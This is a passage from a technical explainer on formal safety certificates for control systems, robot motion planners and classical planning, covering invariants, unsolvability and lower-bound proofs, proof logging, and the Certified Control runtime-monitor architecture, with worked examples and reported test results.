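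Other researchers represent B as a neural network. They train the network on sample states, and a solver then looks for a state that violates a condition. If the solver finds one, training resumes with that state as a new example. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) points out two weaknesses of most such methods that also learn a controller: they assume full knowledge of the system, and their solvers become exponentially slower as networks get deeper.

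Kranzlmüller and colleagues combined training and checking in one program, which passes whole sets of states through the network and computes bounds that enclose every possible output. The training error is zero only if these bounds satisfy all three conditions, so reaching zero proves that the certificate is valid. The method succeeded in all ten runs on each of 13 test problems with up to nine dimensions. For a linear system with eight dimensions, it took 1 second on average, while the established tool FOSSIL took 48 seconds and succeeded in eight of ten runs. FOSSIL was faster on another problem, taking 0.1 seconds compared with 19 for the new method. The new method's success also depends on choosing a suitable network for each problem, since some combinations of network and settings never succeeded in further tests. Because the training program does its own checking, independent evidence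 still requires running the finished network through a separate checker.

In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a certificate and, where the system needs one, a controller. Automatic solvers then try to prove each condition the certificate must meet. Conditions that the solvers can't settle, or that don't suit them, go to the proof assistant Lean. The language model also writes the Lean proofs, but it can't change the statement to be proved, and Lean checks every step.

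One of their examples uses the unit disk again. The system has two variables and a cosine in its equations. It starts within 0.6 of the origin, and the unsafe region is a disk of radius 1 around (2, 2). The model proposed the function 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is positive on the safe side because Cao and colleagues use the opposite sign convention. (Ren and Zhao's paper uses one convention in its explanation and the other in its theorem, so a certificate format should state which one applies.) Solvers quickly confirmed that the controller respects its limits, that the initial states are inside the unit disk and that the unsafe states are outside it. The condition on the boundary contains the cosine, and the only applicable solver stopped without an answer after 30 seconds. Lean accepted the model's third attempt at a proof that the function rises at a rate of at least 0.3 on the unit circle.

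The system verified certificates for 81 of 105 test problems, some of which concerned stability rather than safety. It verified 57 with automatic solvers alone and 60 with Lean alone. Solvers are much faster where they work. For polynomial systems, they took less than 2 seconds on average, while Lean took more than 8 minutes.

Cao and colleagues also rechecked the certificates of five earlier methods. Of the 51 problems that at least one of these methods supports, the methods had certified 19 by their own standards, but only 11 of those certificates met the exact conditions. Some tools leave out a small region around the resting point or tolerate small numerical errors. The other eight systems may well be safe, but a supervisor who sees "verified" would reasonably assume that the tool had checked the stated conditions, not slightly weaker ones.

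### A planner that certifies its own stops

A robot that has to drive somewhere needs both kinds of evidence, that it will reach its goal by some time and that it will never touch a wall on the way. *Planning to Stop* (Zheng, Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes GeoDiff, a planner that provides both for a robot that drives through a doorway, turns and stops in a small space. The robot in the main tests is a rectangle of 90 by 62 centimetres, so its clearance changes whenever it turns.

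For each accepted plan, GeoDiff's claim has this form:

> For every permitted starting state, map or position error, and disturbance, the robot's whole body stays clear of obstacles, the robot can brake safely whenever the rules allow braking, and it makes its final stop inside the requested goal.

One plan has to work for all of these possibilities, which is much harder than choosing a new plan after seeing each disturbance. If the robot brakes early in an emergency, the certificate guarantees only that the stop is safe. The robot has aborted the job and may be far from its goal.

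To prove the claim, the verifier divides the movement into short stretches. For each stretch, it computes a region that encloses every place the body could be, including while braking. It then looks for a direction in which a positive gap separates this region from each obstacle. The region at the end of each segment of the plan must fit inside the permitted starting region of the next. The last region, which encloses all possible stopping positions, must fit inside the goal. The certificate therefore contains a chain of sets, each valid for a limited time, instead of one set that the robot never leaves.

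Tracking which errors are shared keeps these regions from becoming uselessly large. In an example by Zheng and colleagues, a robot and an obstacle are one unit apart, and a common error can shift both by up to 0.3 in the same direction. Each also has a small error of its own. Because the common error cancels, the true distance is between 0.85 and 1.15. A verifier that treated the two shifts as independent would have to allow for distances from 0.25 to 1.75, and would reject many safe plans.

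The guarantee depends on six assumptions:

1. The modelled body, movements and starting states enclose the real ones.
2. The robot's steering errors, delays, inputs and braking stay within the stated bounds.
3. The map covers all occupied space for as long as the certificate is valid.
4. Errors that the verifier treats as shared really have the same physical cause and use the same coordinates.
5. The verifier's calculations always round towards caution.
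6. Every movement and every braking manoeuvre ends within a known time, and computing, driving and stopping all finish before the evidence expires.

The fifth is about the verifier. Checking the certificate cannot confirm the others, which are about the robot and its surroundings.

### Using a failed certificate to repair the plan

Many plans fail only at the end, because some possible stopping positions lie outside the goal. When this happens, GeoDiff records where the robot might stop, the speed setting and why the check failed, and uses this record to calculate a correction.

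In one dimension, the calculation is simple. Let the goal extend 5 centimetres to either side of a mark, and let the robot stop somewhere between 2 and 7 centimetres beyond the mark. Moving the final manoeuvre back by anything from 2 to 7 centimetres puts every possible stop inside the goal. If the stopping positions were spread over more than 10 centimetres, no shift would help, and the planner would have to try a different speed or a different manoeuvre. In two dimensions, GeoDiff encloses the stopping positions in a polygon with corners *vᵢ*, plus a safety radius *r*. A shift by *δ* in direction *d* works if, for every corner,

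‖*vᵢ* + *δd*‖ ≤ *ε* − *r*,

where *ε* is the permitted distance from the goal's centre. The solutions always form a single interval, possibly empty, so the planner can compute them directly.

The correction changes the plan but never the goal. Because the corrected plan moves the robot's body through different space, where it might hit a wall, the verifier checks the whole plan again. GeoDiff tries at most three repairs, moves the end by at most 35 centimetres and reserves a fifth of its compilation time for this work.

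### How many plans GeoDiff could certify

Zheng and colleagues based their main tests on the floor plans of real homes. In the central comparison, each planner had 15 seconds per task, and the robot had to stop within 5 centimetres of its goal. GeoDiff certified 61 of 139 tasks, and the baseline certified 44. The baseline is the same planner without the repairs or a second improvement that stores repeated calculations. Adding only the repairs raised the baseline's result to 50, and adding only the stored calculations raised it to 55.

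The advantage depends on the time available. With 5 seconds per task, GeoDiff certified 20 tasks, while the version without repairs certified 22, because repairs take time that could be used to try other routes. A looser goal tolerance doesn't always help. In a separate test with a wheelchair-shaped robot, GeoDiff certified 109 of 270 tasks with a tolerance of 5 centimetres and 97 with a tolerance of 15, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the time limit on the search.

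They also took routes from three existing planners, converted them to GeoDiff's format and passed them to the same verifier:

| Planner | Routes found (of 139) | Certified (of 139) |
|---|---|---|
| Smac State Lattice | 119 | 13 |
| DDR-opt | 111 | 9 |
| Smac Hybrid-A\* | 124 | 2 |

The best external planner found a route for 119 tasks, but the verifier could certify only 13. These figures include GeoDiff's repairs where they helped.

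The other 106 routes weren't necessarily dangerous, because the verifier checked a different movement from the one the planner had proposed. The verifier only supports certain ways of stopping, so the converter replaced the end of each route with a straight stretch of 25 centimetres. An engineer who knows the external planner well might write a better converter, but all 119 routes were converted successfully, and the 106 failed at a later stage.

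The most likely explanation is that the planners weren't designed to leave the margin that a proof needs. A planner that looks for a short route may send the robot so close to a door frame that the nominal path is clear but the region of possible positions touches the frame. It may also bring the robot to the goal at an angle from which braking errors carry it out again. With segment pictures, a site can often let its planner work as usual and add the certificate afterwards, at least for small fleets. For motion in tight spaces, however, these results suggest that the planner has to search from the start for a plan that it can certify.

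Even so, an ordinary planner can be a useful second source of plans. The Smac State Lattice routes led to certificates for seven tasks on which GeoDiff failed. A site that ran both, with 15 seconds for each, would have certified 68 tasks. Using both does not reduce safety, because the same verifier checks every plan.

### How these certificates fail

**The dynamics are wrong.** The three checks on an invariant apply to the model. If the spiral's real factor is 1.02 instead of 0.9, the point moves outwards and enters the forbidden region at step 12, even though the unit disk passes every check for 0.9. In *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World*, an interview by Creighton (2018), André Platzer, a computer scientist who builds proof tools for cyber-physical systems, gives the example of a self-driving car that assumes another car is speeding up when it is slowing down. Platzer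 hopes to give such systems several models of reality, so that they can switch when one is wrong. The kind of monitor that Mitsch and colleagues recommend can catch such an error while the machine is running.

**The disturbances exceed the bound.** If each step also pushes the point by up to 0.1, the unit disk remains an invariant, since 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. A stronger push can move the point out of the disk. A larger disk can still certify the system for any push below 0.12, but beyond that limit repeated outward pushes can drive the point into the forbidden region.

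The robot's own software can break the bounds too. Zheng and colleagues tested a simple program that steered simulated robots along certified routes but ignored the rest of the certified plan, such as its speeds and braking rules. The proof covered only the complete plan. In 710 runs, the program caused two collisions, both on the same task and with added disturbances.

**The evidence has expired.** GeoDiff ties each certificate to one set of evidence about the surroundings, and that evidence has an expiry time. The sixth assumption requires the robot to compute, drive and stop before then, but it doesn't include time for a supervisor to approve the plan. If approval is required, the site must count that time too. For example, if the evidence is valid for 60 seconds, planning takes 15, and driving and braking take 30, the supervisor has 15 seconds to decide. After that, the planner needs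 fresh evidence and a new certificate, even if nothing on the floor appears to have changed. Stopping doesn't remove the problem, because a safely parked robot may still be in the way of the next forklift.

**The supervisor misreads a refusal.** When GeoDiff fails to certify a plan, the task is "unresolved". Any of the 78 tasks it failed to certify in the main test may still be possible. Zheng and colleagues built them to look feasible but did not show that each has a plan that tolerates all the permitted errors. Across all their tests on home floor plans, four valid certificates counted as failures because they arrived after the deadline.

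Cao and colleagues classify a proposed certificate as verified, rejected or unresolved. "Rejected" means that the program found a state that violates a condition. This is evidence against the proposed function but not against the system, just as the square's failure did not show whether the spiral was safe. To show that the system is unsafe, a program must find a path from a permitted start into the forbidden region, and a time at which the path enters that region is again sufficient evidence.

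The supervisor needs to know what the robot does after a refusal. Waiting is safe if the robot is standing in a place the current evidence covers. If it is already moving, refusing the next plan is safe only if the robot still has a certified way to stop.

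## Showing that no plan exists or that none is cheaper

A plan is its own certificate, because a program can check it by carrying out the steps on paper. Such a program is called a plan validator, and VAL and INVAL are two well-known ones. In the simplest planning language, STRIPS, a state is the set of facts that are currently true. Each action *a* has preconditions, facts it adds, facts it deletes and a cost. For each action in the plan, the validator does the following:

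1. Check that the current state *s* contains all the preconditions.
2. Replace *s* with (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). In other words, remove the deleted facts and then put in the added ones.
3. Add the action's cost to the total.

At the end, the validator checks that the state contains every goal fact. The work of validation grows in proportion to the length of the plan. Wang and Abdulaziz point to validators proved correct with a proof assistant, both for plans like these and for plans whose actions have durations.

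Replaying a plan can't show that it has the lowest possible cost. The international planning competition has had this problem since 2004, when it introduced a track for optimal planners. According to Mugdan and colleagues, the organisers computed the lowest costs in advance with solvers written for each type of problem, or proved lower bounds on paper. These methods require preparation, so a warehouse can't use them for a job that arrived the same day.

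### A key behind a locked door

A robot in room A has to open a locked door, but the only key lies behind the door in room B. The robot can be at its dock in room A, at the door in room A, or in room B. It has these actions:

| Action | What it requires | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Drive between the dock and the door | The robot is in room A | The robot's place in room A |
| Unlock the door | The robot is at the door and has the key | The door is open |
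| Go through the door | The door is open and the robot is next to it | The robot is in the other room |
| Pick up the key | The robot is in room B with the key | The robot has the key |

With three places, a key that the robot either has or doesn't have, and a door that is either locked or open, there are 12 states. The robot can reach only two of them. In both it is in room A without the key, and the door is locked. These two states form an invariant, and three checks prove that no plan exists:

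- **The set contains the start.** The robot starts at the dock without the key, and the door is locked.
- **No action leads out of the set.** Driving only changes the robot's place in room A. Unlocking requires the key, going through requires an open door, and picking up the key requires being in room B.
- **The set contains no goal.** The door is locked in both states.

The robot can therefore never open the door, however many steps it takes. A supervisor can follow this argument without knowing how the planner searches.

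As with the square and the spiral, a set that looks just as sensible may fail. The set of all states in which the door is locked and the robot doesn't have the key includes the state in which the robot is in room B. The robot can never reach that state, but from there it could pick up the key and so leave the set.

### Why some certificates are very long

If room A also contains 20 lamps that the robot can switch on and off, the number of reachable states rises from two to more than two million, and every further lamp doubles it. A certificate that lists all the states soon becomes too long to use. But the description "the robot is in room A without the key, and the door is locked" still covers every reachable state. The only extra check is that switching a lamp changes none of these facts.

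A certificate's length therefore depends on how briefly the planner can describe a suitable set. Many tasks have a short description, but some probably have none, so certificates can be exponentially long in the worst case. Even when one exists, a planner may not find it, because a search visits states one at a time and doesn't automatically detect that the lamps are irrelevant.

### Unsolvability certificates

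In 2017 and 2018, Salomé Eriksson, Gabriele Röger and Malte Helmert of the University of Basel introduced two forms of certificate for unsolvable tasks. The set in the door example illustrates the basic idea. In the conference talk slides *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Planning*, Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025) call such a set a separating set because it separates the start from the goal.

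The 2018 version, which Mugdan and colleagues summarise, is a proof system in which a set of states is dead if no plan can include any of them. A certificate is a list of statements, each of which is either that one set lies inside another or that a set is dead. The last statement is that the initial state is dead.

Suppose room A also has a ramp down to a cellar. The robot can't get back up, and the cellar contains no key. A proof could go like this:

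1. The cellar states contain no goal and no action leads out of them, so they are dead.
2. The room A states contain no goal, and every action leads either to another room A state or to the cellar, so they are dead too.
3. The start is one of the room A states, so no plan exists.

Different parts of a planner can supply different lines of this proof. Planners often use an estimate to discard states without exploring them. Here the lines that rule out the cellar could come from the estimate, and the other lines from the search.

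Deadness follows from a few general rules, which somebody proves correct once, so the checker only has to confirm that the planner applied each rule properly. Whether one set lies inside another depends on the task, so the checker has to compute it. The planner must therefore describe its sets in a format that allows fast comparisons, such as a binary decision diagram, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the facts in a state. Mugdan and colleagues note that a planner whose parts need different formats can cause difficulties.

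### Adding the cost

Suppose a caretaker puts a spare key in a cupboard in room A. The robot takes two minutes to drive between the dock and the door, three between the dock and the cupboard, and four between the cupboard and the door. Picking up a key and unlocking the door take one minute each. The planner returns a plan to drive from the dock to the cupboard, take the key, drive to the door and unlock it, which takes 3 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 9 minutes. It also outputs a claim that no plan is faster.

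The lower-bound certificates of Dold and colleagues use pairs of a state and the cost so far. A suitable set for this task contains the following pairs:

| State | Costs so far that belong to the set |
|---|---|
| At the dock without a key, door locked | 0 or more |
| At the door without a key, door locked | 2 or more |
| At the cupboard without a key, door locked | 3 or more |
| At the cupboard with the key, door locked | 4 or more |
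| At the dock with the key, door locked | 7 or more |
| At the door with the key, door locked | 8 or more |
| Door open | 9 or more |

The certificate includes proofs of three statements about this set:

- **Initial-state lemma:** the set contains the start with cost 0.
- **Inductivity lemma:** no action leads from a pair in the set to a pair outside it. For example, if the robot is at the cupboard with the key after at least 4 minutes, it reaches the door after at least 8.
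- **Goal lemma:** the set contains no pair in which the door is open and the cost is below 9.

A lower-cost plan would start inside the set, stay inside it and end with an open door at a cost below 9, which the goal lemma rules out.

The numbers don't have to be exact. The table could put 6 instead of 7 for the robot at the dock with the key, because driving to the door would still bring the total to 8. With 5, the certificate would fail, because the robot could reach the door with a total of 7, which is not in the set.

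Traytel (2026) notes in *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning* that the same format can prove that no plan exists if the bound is high enough. The version with one key has 12 states. If it had a plan, one of its cheapest plans would never visit a state twice and so would have at most 11 actions. If no action costs more than 4 minutes, that plan would cost at most 44 minutes. A certificate that no plan costs less than 45 minutes therefore shows that no plan exists.

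### How A* writes the proof as it searches

A planner using A\* search records the lowest known cost *g* of reaching each state and an estimate *h* that never exceeds the true remaining cost. It repeatedly takes the state with the lowest *g* + *h*. If that state is a goal, the planner stops. Otherwise it expands the state, meaning that it generates all the state's successors.

When A\* finds a plan of cost *B*, it has expanded every state with *g* + *h* below *B* and every state that the plan passes through before the goal. The certificate lists each expanded state individually, with a cost of *g* or more. These states include the first six rows of the table above. A\* has also generated states that it never expanded because *g* + *h* was too high. For these, the heuristic, which is the program that computes the estimate *h*, has to supply its own proof that they can't lead to a plan of cost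 below *B*.

Suppose room A has a loading bay eight minutes from the dock. The heuristic ignores where the robot is and counts only the minutes for picking up a key and unlocking the door. It estimates 2 minutes without a key, 1 with a key and 0 once the door is open. (This is a small pattern database: the planner solves a simplified task in advance and stores the remaining costs.) For the loading bay, *g* + *h* is 8 + 2 = 10, so A\* finds the nine-minute plan without ever expanding it. The heuristic adds these pairs to the set:

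- no key and a cost of at least 7,
- a key, a locked door and a cost of at least 8,
- an open door and a cost of at least 9.

The loading bay, without a key and at cost 8, is among them. Picking up a key takes the robot from the first group to the second, unlocking takes it from the second to the third, and driving only increases the cost. No action leads out of the three groups, and they contain no open door at a cost below 9. The planner combines these groups with the expanded states, and the combined set satisfies all three lemmas.

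A\* can't determine *B* until it has found the plan, so during the search it writes placeholders such as "a cost of at least *B* − 2" and replaces *B* with 9 at the end. Writing the proof while the algorithm is running is called proof logging.

Dold and colleagues write everything as pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities between sums of variables that can only be 0 or 1. These make it easy to calculate with costs. For example, let *x*, *y* and *z* be 1 if a robot is using the first, second or third charger, and suppose that at least one charger in every pair is in use:

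*x* + *y* ≥ 1, *y* + *z* ≥ 1, *x* + *z* ≥ 1.

Adding these gives 2*x* + 2*y* + 2*z* ≥ 3. The proof system lets the planner divide by 2 and round up, which gives *x* + *y* + *z* ≥ 2, so at least two chargers are in use. For many steps the planner only has to write down the conclusion. The checker then assumes the opposite and works out which values this forces until it reaches a contradiction. The existing checker VeriPB can do this.

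### Why the overhead is a constant factor

Dold and colleagues argue that logging multiplies the running time of A\* by at most a constant, because each entry corresponds to work that A\* does anyway:

- Describing an expanded state takes time proportional to the number of facts, and so does generating the state.
- For every action in an expanded state, A\* logs a short proof that the successor is in the set, but it also has to generate that successor.
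- At the end, it adds one short step for each state it has seen but not expanded, and a few more for the lemmas.

This holds only if the heuristic's logging also adds at most a constant factor. Dold and colleagues show how to achieve this for pattern databases and for hᵐᵃˣ, an estimate that assumes facts stay true once they become true. A pattern database uses the same set for every state, so the planner needs to write only one proof that no action leaves the set, but with hᵐᵃˣ it needs a new set and a new proof for every state it evaluates.

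The paper contains no experiments, so the constant could be 2 or 50. The proof also grows with the search, so if A\* expands a billion states, the proof describes a billion states. Traytel has shown with a proof assistant that a finished A\* run yields a valid certificate with either heuristic. But that work doesn't cover proof length, so the claim about overhead still rests on the argument in the paper.

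### What certification costs in practice

Mugdan and colleagues did measure the cost of their two older methods, one based on unsolvability certificates and one that records the planner's reasoning. These are their results for 1,190 test tasks in which every action costs the same:

| Method | Solved without a certificate | Certificate produced | Certificate confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolvability, with hᵐᵃˣ | 549 | 292 | 278 |
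| Unsolvability, with a stronger estimate | 549 | 339 | 316 |
| Recorded reasoning, no estimate | 413 | 372 | 364 |
| Recorded reasoning, with hᵐᵃˣ | 448 | 380 | 324 |

The planner without an estimate solved the fewest tasks but had the most confirmed answers. With hᵐᵃˣ, the certificate needs a separate proof for every state that the estimate allowed A\* to skip, which makes it much larger. A site that acts only on certified results should therefore compare planners by how many answers they certify in time, rather than by speed.

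Dold and colleagues' format might reduce this overhead, especially for pattern databases, which compute distances backwards from the goal. Dold and colleagues see no clear way for the older method to certify the resulting estimates without exploring the simplified task again for each one.

A supervisor has to wait for the solver to log a proof and for the proof to be checked. Solvers for related problems give some idea of how much time this adds. A MaxSAT solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions at the lowest total penalty. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* describes how to add proof logging to WMaxCDCL, which was part of winning entries in the 2023 and 2024 MaxSAT competitions. In most cases, logging didn't slow the solver down significantly, but checking the proofs remains a challenge.

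The solver saves time by abandoning an attempt once it can tell that the attempt won't beat the best solution so far. Suppose that solution has a penalty of 10. If the solver finds three separate groups of conditions that will add at least 3, 3 and 4 to the penalty, it can abandon the attempt, because the total will be at least 10. The proof then has to justify each group.

Some of its other shortcuts are harder to justify. For instance, the solver treats these two conditions as the same:

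12*x* + 5*y* + 4*z* ≥ 6 and 12*x* + 5*y* + 4*z* ≥ 9.

They are equivalent because the sum can only be 0, 4, 5, 9, 12, 16, 17 or 21. In general, deciding whether such a sum can take a particular value is NP-hard. But the solver has already built a diagram of the possible values, so it can write the proof in a single pass over the diagram. If it didn't log the proof, anyone who wanted one later would have to reconstruct this information.

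### Plans with durations

Many jobs depend on how long actions take and which of them overlap. Wang and Abdulaziz give the example of a dark cellar with three broken fuses and one match. The match burns for five seconds, and mending a fuse takes two seconds of continuous light. The person has only one free hand and must mend one fuse at a time, so mending all three takes six seconds and no plan exists.

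Planners for such tasks would need substantial changes to produce short certificates. Wang and Abdulaziz therefore use a different kind of program to prove that a task is unsolvable:

1. A translator turns the planning task into a network of timed automata. A timed automaton is a diagram of situations and transitions, with clocks that measure how much time has passed.
2. A model checker searches for a run of the network that reaches the goal. If it finds none, it outputs a certificate.
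3. A certificate checker examines the certificate.

They proved the translator correct with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, and other researchers had already done the same for the certificate checker. The model checker does the difficult search and can remain unverified, because the certificate checker would reject a faulty certificate. The certificate checker can't catch errors in the translation, so the translator needs its own proof.

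The translation gives each action its own automaton, which tracks whether the action is inactive, starting, running or ending. Clocks measure how long ago it started and ended. For each fact, such as the match burning, the network also counts the running actions that need it, and blocks any action that would make it false while the count is above zero. Even for the three fuses, the network needs 27 conditions on the clocks to stop one repair from starting at the same instant as another starts or ends, so errors are easy to make and hard to spot. Wang and Abdulaziz report that their proof closes gaps in earlier, informal ones.

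The translation is deliberately too permissive about conditions that a number has to meet throughout an action, because the network checks them only when the action starts and ends. For example, if a robot's battery must stay above 20% during a lift, the network would accept a run in which the charge briefly drops to 15% halfway through. The network may therefore contain runs that correspond to no valid plan, but it never leaves out a valid plan. If no run reaches the goal, the task is unsolvable. If the model checker finds a run that does, a validator still has to check whether it is a real plan.

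The translation also rejects tasks that involve division and accepts only whole numbers, except for durations. Wang and Abdulaziz conclude from their experiments that the system is practical within these limits. A site could keep its usual planner for finding plans and run this system only when the planner fails.

### Proving that no collision-free path exists

A robot arm or a vehicle can take infinitely many positions, so a certificate can't list them all. Planners that grow a tree of random movements, such as MAPS-X, can't prove that no path exists.

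One way to prove that no path exists is to find a barrier between the start and the goal that the robot can't cross. Suppose a round robot one metre in diameter has to get from one room to another, and the only connection is a doorway 90 centimetres wide. The robot's centre would have to cross the straight line between the door posts. Every point on that line is at most 45 centimetres from the nearer post, but the robot's radius is 50 centimetres, so it would hit a post wherever it tried to cross.

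This argument again has three parts: the start is on one side of the barrier, the goal is on the other, and the robot would be in a collision at every point of the barrier. Without a collision, the robot can therefore reach only positions on the same side as the start.

For the doorway, one calculation covers the whole barrier. Without such a formula, a program can divide the barrier into small pieces and prove for each piece that the robot collides everywhere in it. Ten equal pieces are enough here because the middle of each piece is at most 45 centimetres from the nearer post, and every other point in the piece is within 4.5 centimetres of the middle, so the whole piece is less than 50 centimetres from that post.

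A planner needs far more pieces to prove that a gap is slightly too narrow than to prove that it is much too narrow. If the doorway were 99.8 centimetres wide, the same method would need about 500. If it were exactly one metre wide, the robot would touch both posts in the middle of the doorway, and the method would never finish, however small the pieces.

The number of dimensions matters even more. Whether a rectangular vehicle fits through a doorway depends on its heading as well as its position, so the barrier is a surface in a three-dimensional space. A configuration of an arm with six joints has six angles, so the barrier has five dimensions. With 100 pieces in each direction, the round robot needs 100 pieces, the rectangular vehicle 10,000 and the arm 10 billion. A program can save work by using larger pieces where the robot is deep inside an obstacle, but covering the barrier with pieces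 still quickly becomes impractical as the number of joints grows.

Designers can avoid having to check infinitely many positions by dividing the floor into a grid of cells and certifying that no plan exists on the grid. But such a certificate only covers movements along the grid. In Almagor and Lahijanian's tests, for instance, the coarser grids treated a passable corridor as blocked. A planner using one of those grids could have correctly certified that the grid contained no route through the corridor, but a supervisor would have been wrong to conclude that the real corridor was impassable.

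### What a supervisor can do with the result

With proof that no plan exists, the supervisor can stop the search instead of giving the planner another hour. If a plan takes nine minutes and a certificate shows that no plan takes less, further optimisation is pointless. The same lower bound can show that a deadline is impossible to meet. If the door has to be open in eight minutes, this robot can't do it, even though a plan exists.

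The supervisor can then change the task or add resources. In the cellar, two fuses instead of three would be feasible, and so would all three with a second match. An engineer can use an unsolvability certificate to rule out changes that won't help, although it doesn't show which change to make. The old set remains a valid proof as long as the start hasn't changed and no new action leads out of the set. In the door example, the proof still holds with a faster robot or better lighting in room A, so the planner doesn't need to run again. Taking a spare key from the cupboard does lead out of the set, so another search is worthwhile. The search may still find no plan, because some actions lead out of the set without bringing the goal within reach, such as going through a side door into an empty yard.

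A certificate covers only the task as the solver received it. Engineers often describe a task with general rules, and a program called a grounder expands these into a long list of specific conditions for the solver. The certificate does not cover this translation. *Towards a Certifying Grounder* (Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues, 2026) describes a grounder that logs a proof that its translation is correct. Checking the proof takes at most a small multiple of the time the translation takes.

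A certified translation can't correct errors in the original rules or data. In one of the paper's examples, two pigeons must fit into one hole, and each hole holds only one pigeon, so the task is impossible. But if the data also list the first pigeon as a hole, the solver finds a solution, because no rule prevents a pigeon from being a hole. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make in a warehouse. If somebody forgets to enter a charger, the planner may certify that a feasible job is impossible.

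A short certificate helps the supervisor look for such mistakes because it shows which facts the proof relies on. In the door example, these are that the robot is in room A, that it has no key and that the door is locked. The state of the 20 lamps doesn't matter. The proof also relies on the list of actions being complete, so before sending a person in to do the job by hand, the supervisor should ask somebody who knows the building whether there is another key or another way in.

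## Building the checker and trusting its inputs

A supervisor can follow the argument about the locked door without help, but relies on a program to check most other certificates, such as a lower bound on cost or an invariant in five dimensions. If that program has a bug or accepts a false sensor reading, the supervisor may approve a dangerous plan.

The trusted base consists of the parts that must work correctly for the safety guarantee to hold. If a checker examines every plan before the robots move, the planner is outside the trusted base, because the checker will reject its mistakes. The trusted base still includes the checker, the brakes and any sensors that supply the checker's data.

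A large trusted base takes a lot of work to verify. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 10,000 lines of code. Verifying it took about 200,000 lines of handwritten proof and 25 to 30 person-years. Testing also takes a lot of work. A self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that it causes fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, and any change to its software would undermine that evidence.

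A designer also has to justify leaving a component out of the trusted base. If the planner can overwrite the checker's memory or send commands straight to the motors, a planner bug can still cause a collision.

### Why an ordinary monitor falls short

Many machines have a runtime monitor, a program that checks each action just before the machine carries it out. Jackson and colleagues want a self-driving car's monitor to be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive. A verifiable monitor is simple enough for a formal proof or exhaustive testing. A tolerant monitor intervenes only when the proposed action is dangerous. A sensitive monitor keeps the car safe in a wide range of typical conditions, so one that brakes too late and only makes a collision less severe doesn't qualify.

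Jackson and colleagues argue that a monitor that interprets the sensor data itself can't be sensitive, tolerant and simple enough to verify. Suppose a car is driving through snow using LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. A monitor that brakes whenever a pulse comes back from within the stopping distance will stop for snowflakes, so it isn't tolerant. One that brakes only when at least 10% of the pulses come back from that close will miss a motorcycle that reflects fewer than that, so it isn't sensitive. To tell snow from motorcycles, the monitor needs a filtering algorithm, which they expect would make it too complex to verify.

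This argument is weaker than it looks for snow. The filter in their experiments relies on about 2,000 lines of library code, a fifth the size of seL4. The harder problem is probably deciding what to prove, because a proof would need a definition of snow. Richmond (2020), in *"Certified Control" Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, a thesis from the same project, says this is difficult to formulate. The argument is much stronger for camera images, because the monitor would generally need a neural network, and nobody has a precise specification of the right output for every image.

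### How Certified Control works

Certified Control leaves the interpretation to the car's main controller, which has to justify every action to the monitor. For each action, the controller sends a certificate with up to three parts:

1. the proposed action, such as driving on at the current speed,
2. sensor data that the sensor has signed,
3. where necessary, the conclusion that the monitor should draw from the data, such as the position of the lane lines.

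A LiDAR reading is good evidence because it has a direct physical meaning: the straight line from the sensor to the point of reflection was empty. The controller runs its snow filter, discards the readings that end on snowflakes and selects some of the others. The monitor then makes three checks:

- **Distance:** every reading ends at or beyond the stopping distance.
- **Spread:** the readings reach from one edge of the lane to the other, and from the bottom to the top of the space the car needs.
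- **Density:** the gaps between neighbouring readings are small enough.

To compare gaps, the monitor projects all readings onto an upright plane at the stopping distance *d*. A reading *f* metres ahead, *r* metres to the right and *u* metres up becomes the point (*r* · *d*/*f*, *u* · *d*/*f*) on this plane.

Suppose the largest permitted gap within a row of readings is 50 centimetres. Any stretch of the lane wider than that contains at least one reading from each row. An obstacle 60 centimetres wide and tall enough to reach a row would have stopped at least one pulse, and the reading from that pulse would have failed the distance check.

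Richmond goes through the ways a faulty or malicious controller might try to hide a mailbox ten metres ahead. If the controller includes readings from the mailbox, the distance check fails. If it leaves them out, the certificate has a hole and fails the density check, or the spread check if the hole is at the edge of the lane. The monitor therefore doesn't depend on the snow filter working.

The permitted gap determines what the certificate can rule out. One of Richmond's settings rules out obstacles at least 90 centimetres wide at a distance of 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 miles per hour. That is enough to detect a car, but with this setting Certified Control can miss a motorcycle, as the ordinary monitor can. Smaller gaps would help, but they require more readings and a longer check.

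### Why the sensor signs its data

A controller could also invent readings. To prevent this, the sensor adds a signature that the controller can't produce. In the simplest scheme that Richmond tested, the sensor and the monitor share a secret. The sensor computes a short fingerprint from each reading, the time and the secret. The monitor repeats the calculation and rejects the reading if the fingerprints differ. The controller can choose among signed readings but can't alter them, and the timestamp prevents it from presenting old readings as new.

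Signing and checking 100 readings took 1.4 milliseconds with this shared-secret scheme, 18 milliseconds with Ed25519, a fast public-key method, and more than 500 milliseconds with each of two other methods. The LiDAR completes a scan every 50 milliseconds, so Richmond considers the shared secret and Ed25519 fast enough. But the sensor has to sign the readings before the controller selects which ones to use, so it would have to sign the whole scan. A scan contains more than 25,000 readings, and signing them all individually with the shared secret would take about 160 milliseconds at the measured speed. A production sensor would need faster hardware or a scheme that signs many readings together.

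Signatures show where data came from, not whether it is accurate. Richmond explicitly excludes physical attacks, such as placing reflective surfaces on the road to deflect the laser.

### Tests on a robot car

The researchers tested the LiDAR monitor on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car that did not yet sign its readings. They dropped confetti in front of the car to simulate snow. The controller filtered out the confetti, and the monitor accepted the certificate when the way was clear. They then made the controller filter too aggressively, so it also discarded readings from plastic cables that represented fallen branches. This left a hole in the certificate, so the monitor rejected it.

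Richmond's controller reduces each certificate to about 70 readings, which shortened the monitor's check from 3.3 milliseconds to 0.6 but lengthened the controller's work by the same amount. This is a good trade because only the monitor has to be simple.

In the 2021 paper, the monitor has 32 lines of code and the controller has 2,162, although 2,064 of those belong to two libraries. The first version of the monitor also sorted the readings. The researchers later changed the format to require the controller to deliver them in order, so the trusted base no longer includes Python's sorting function.

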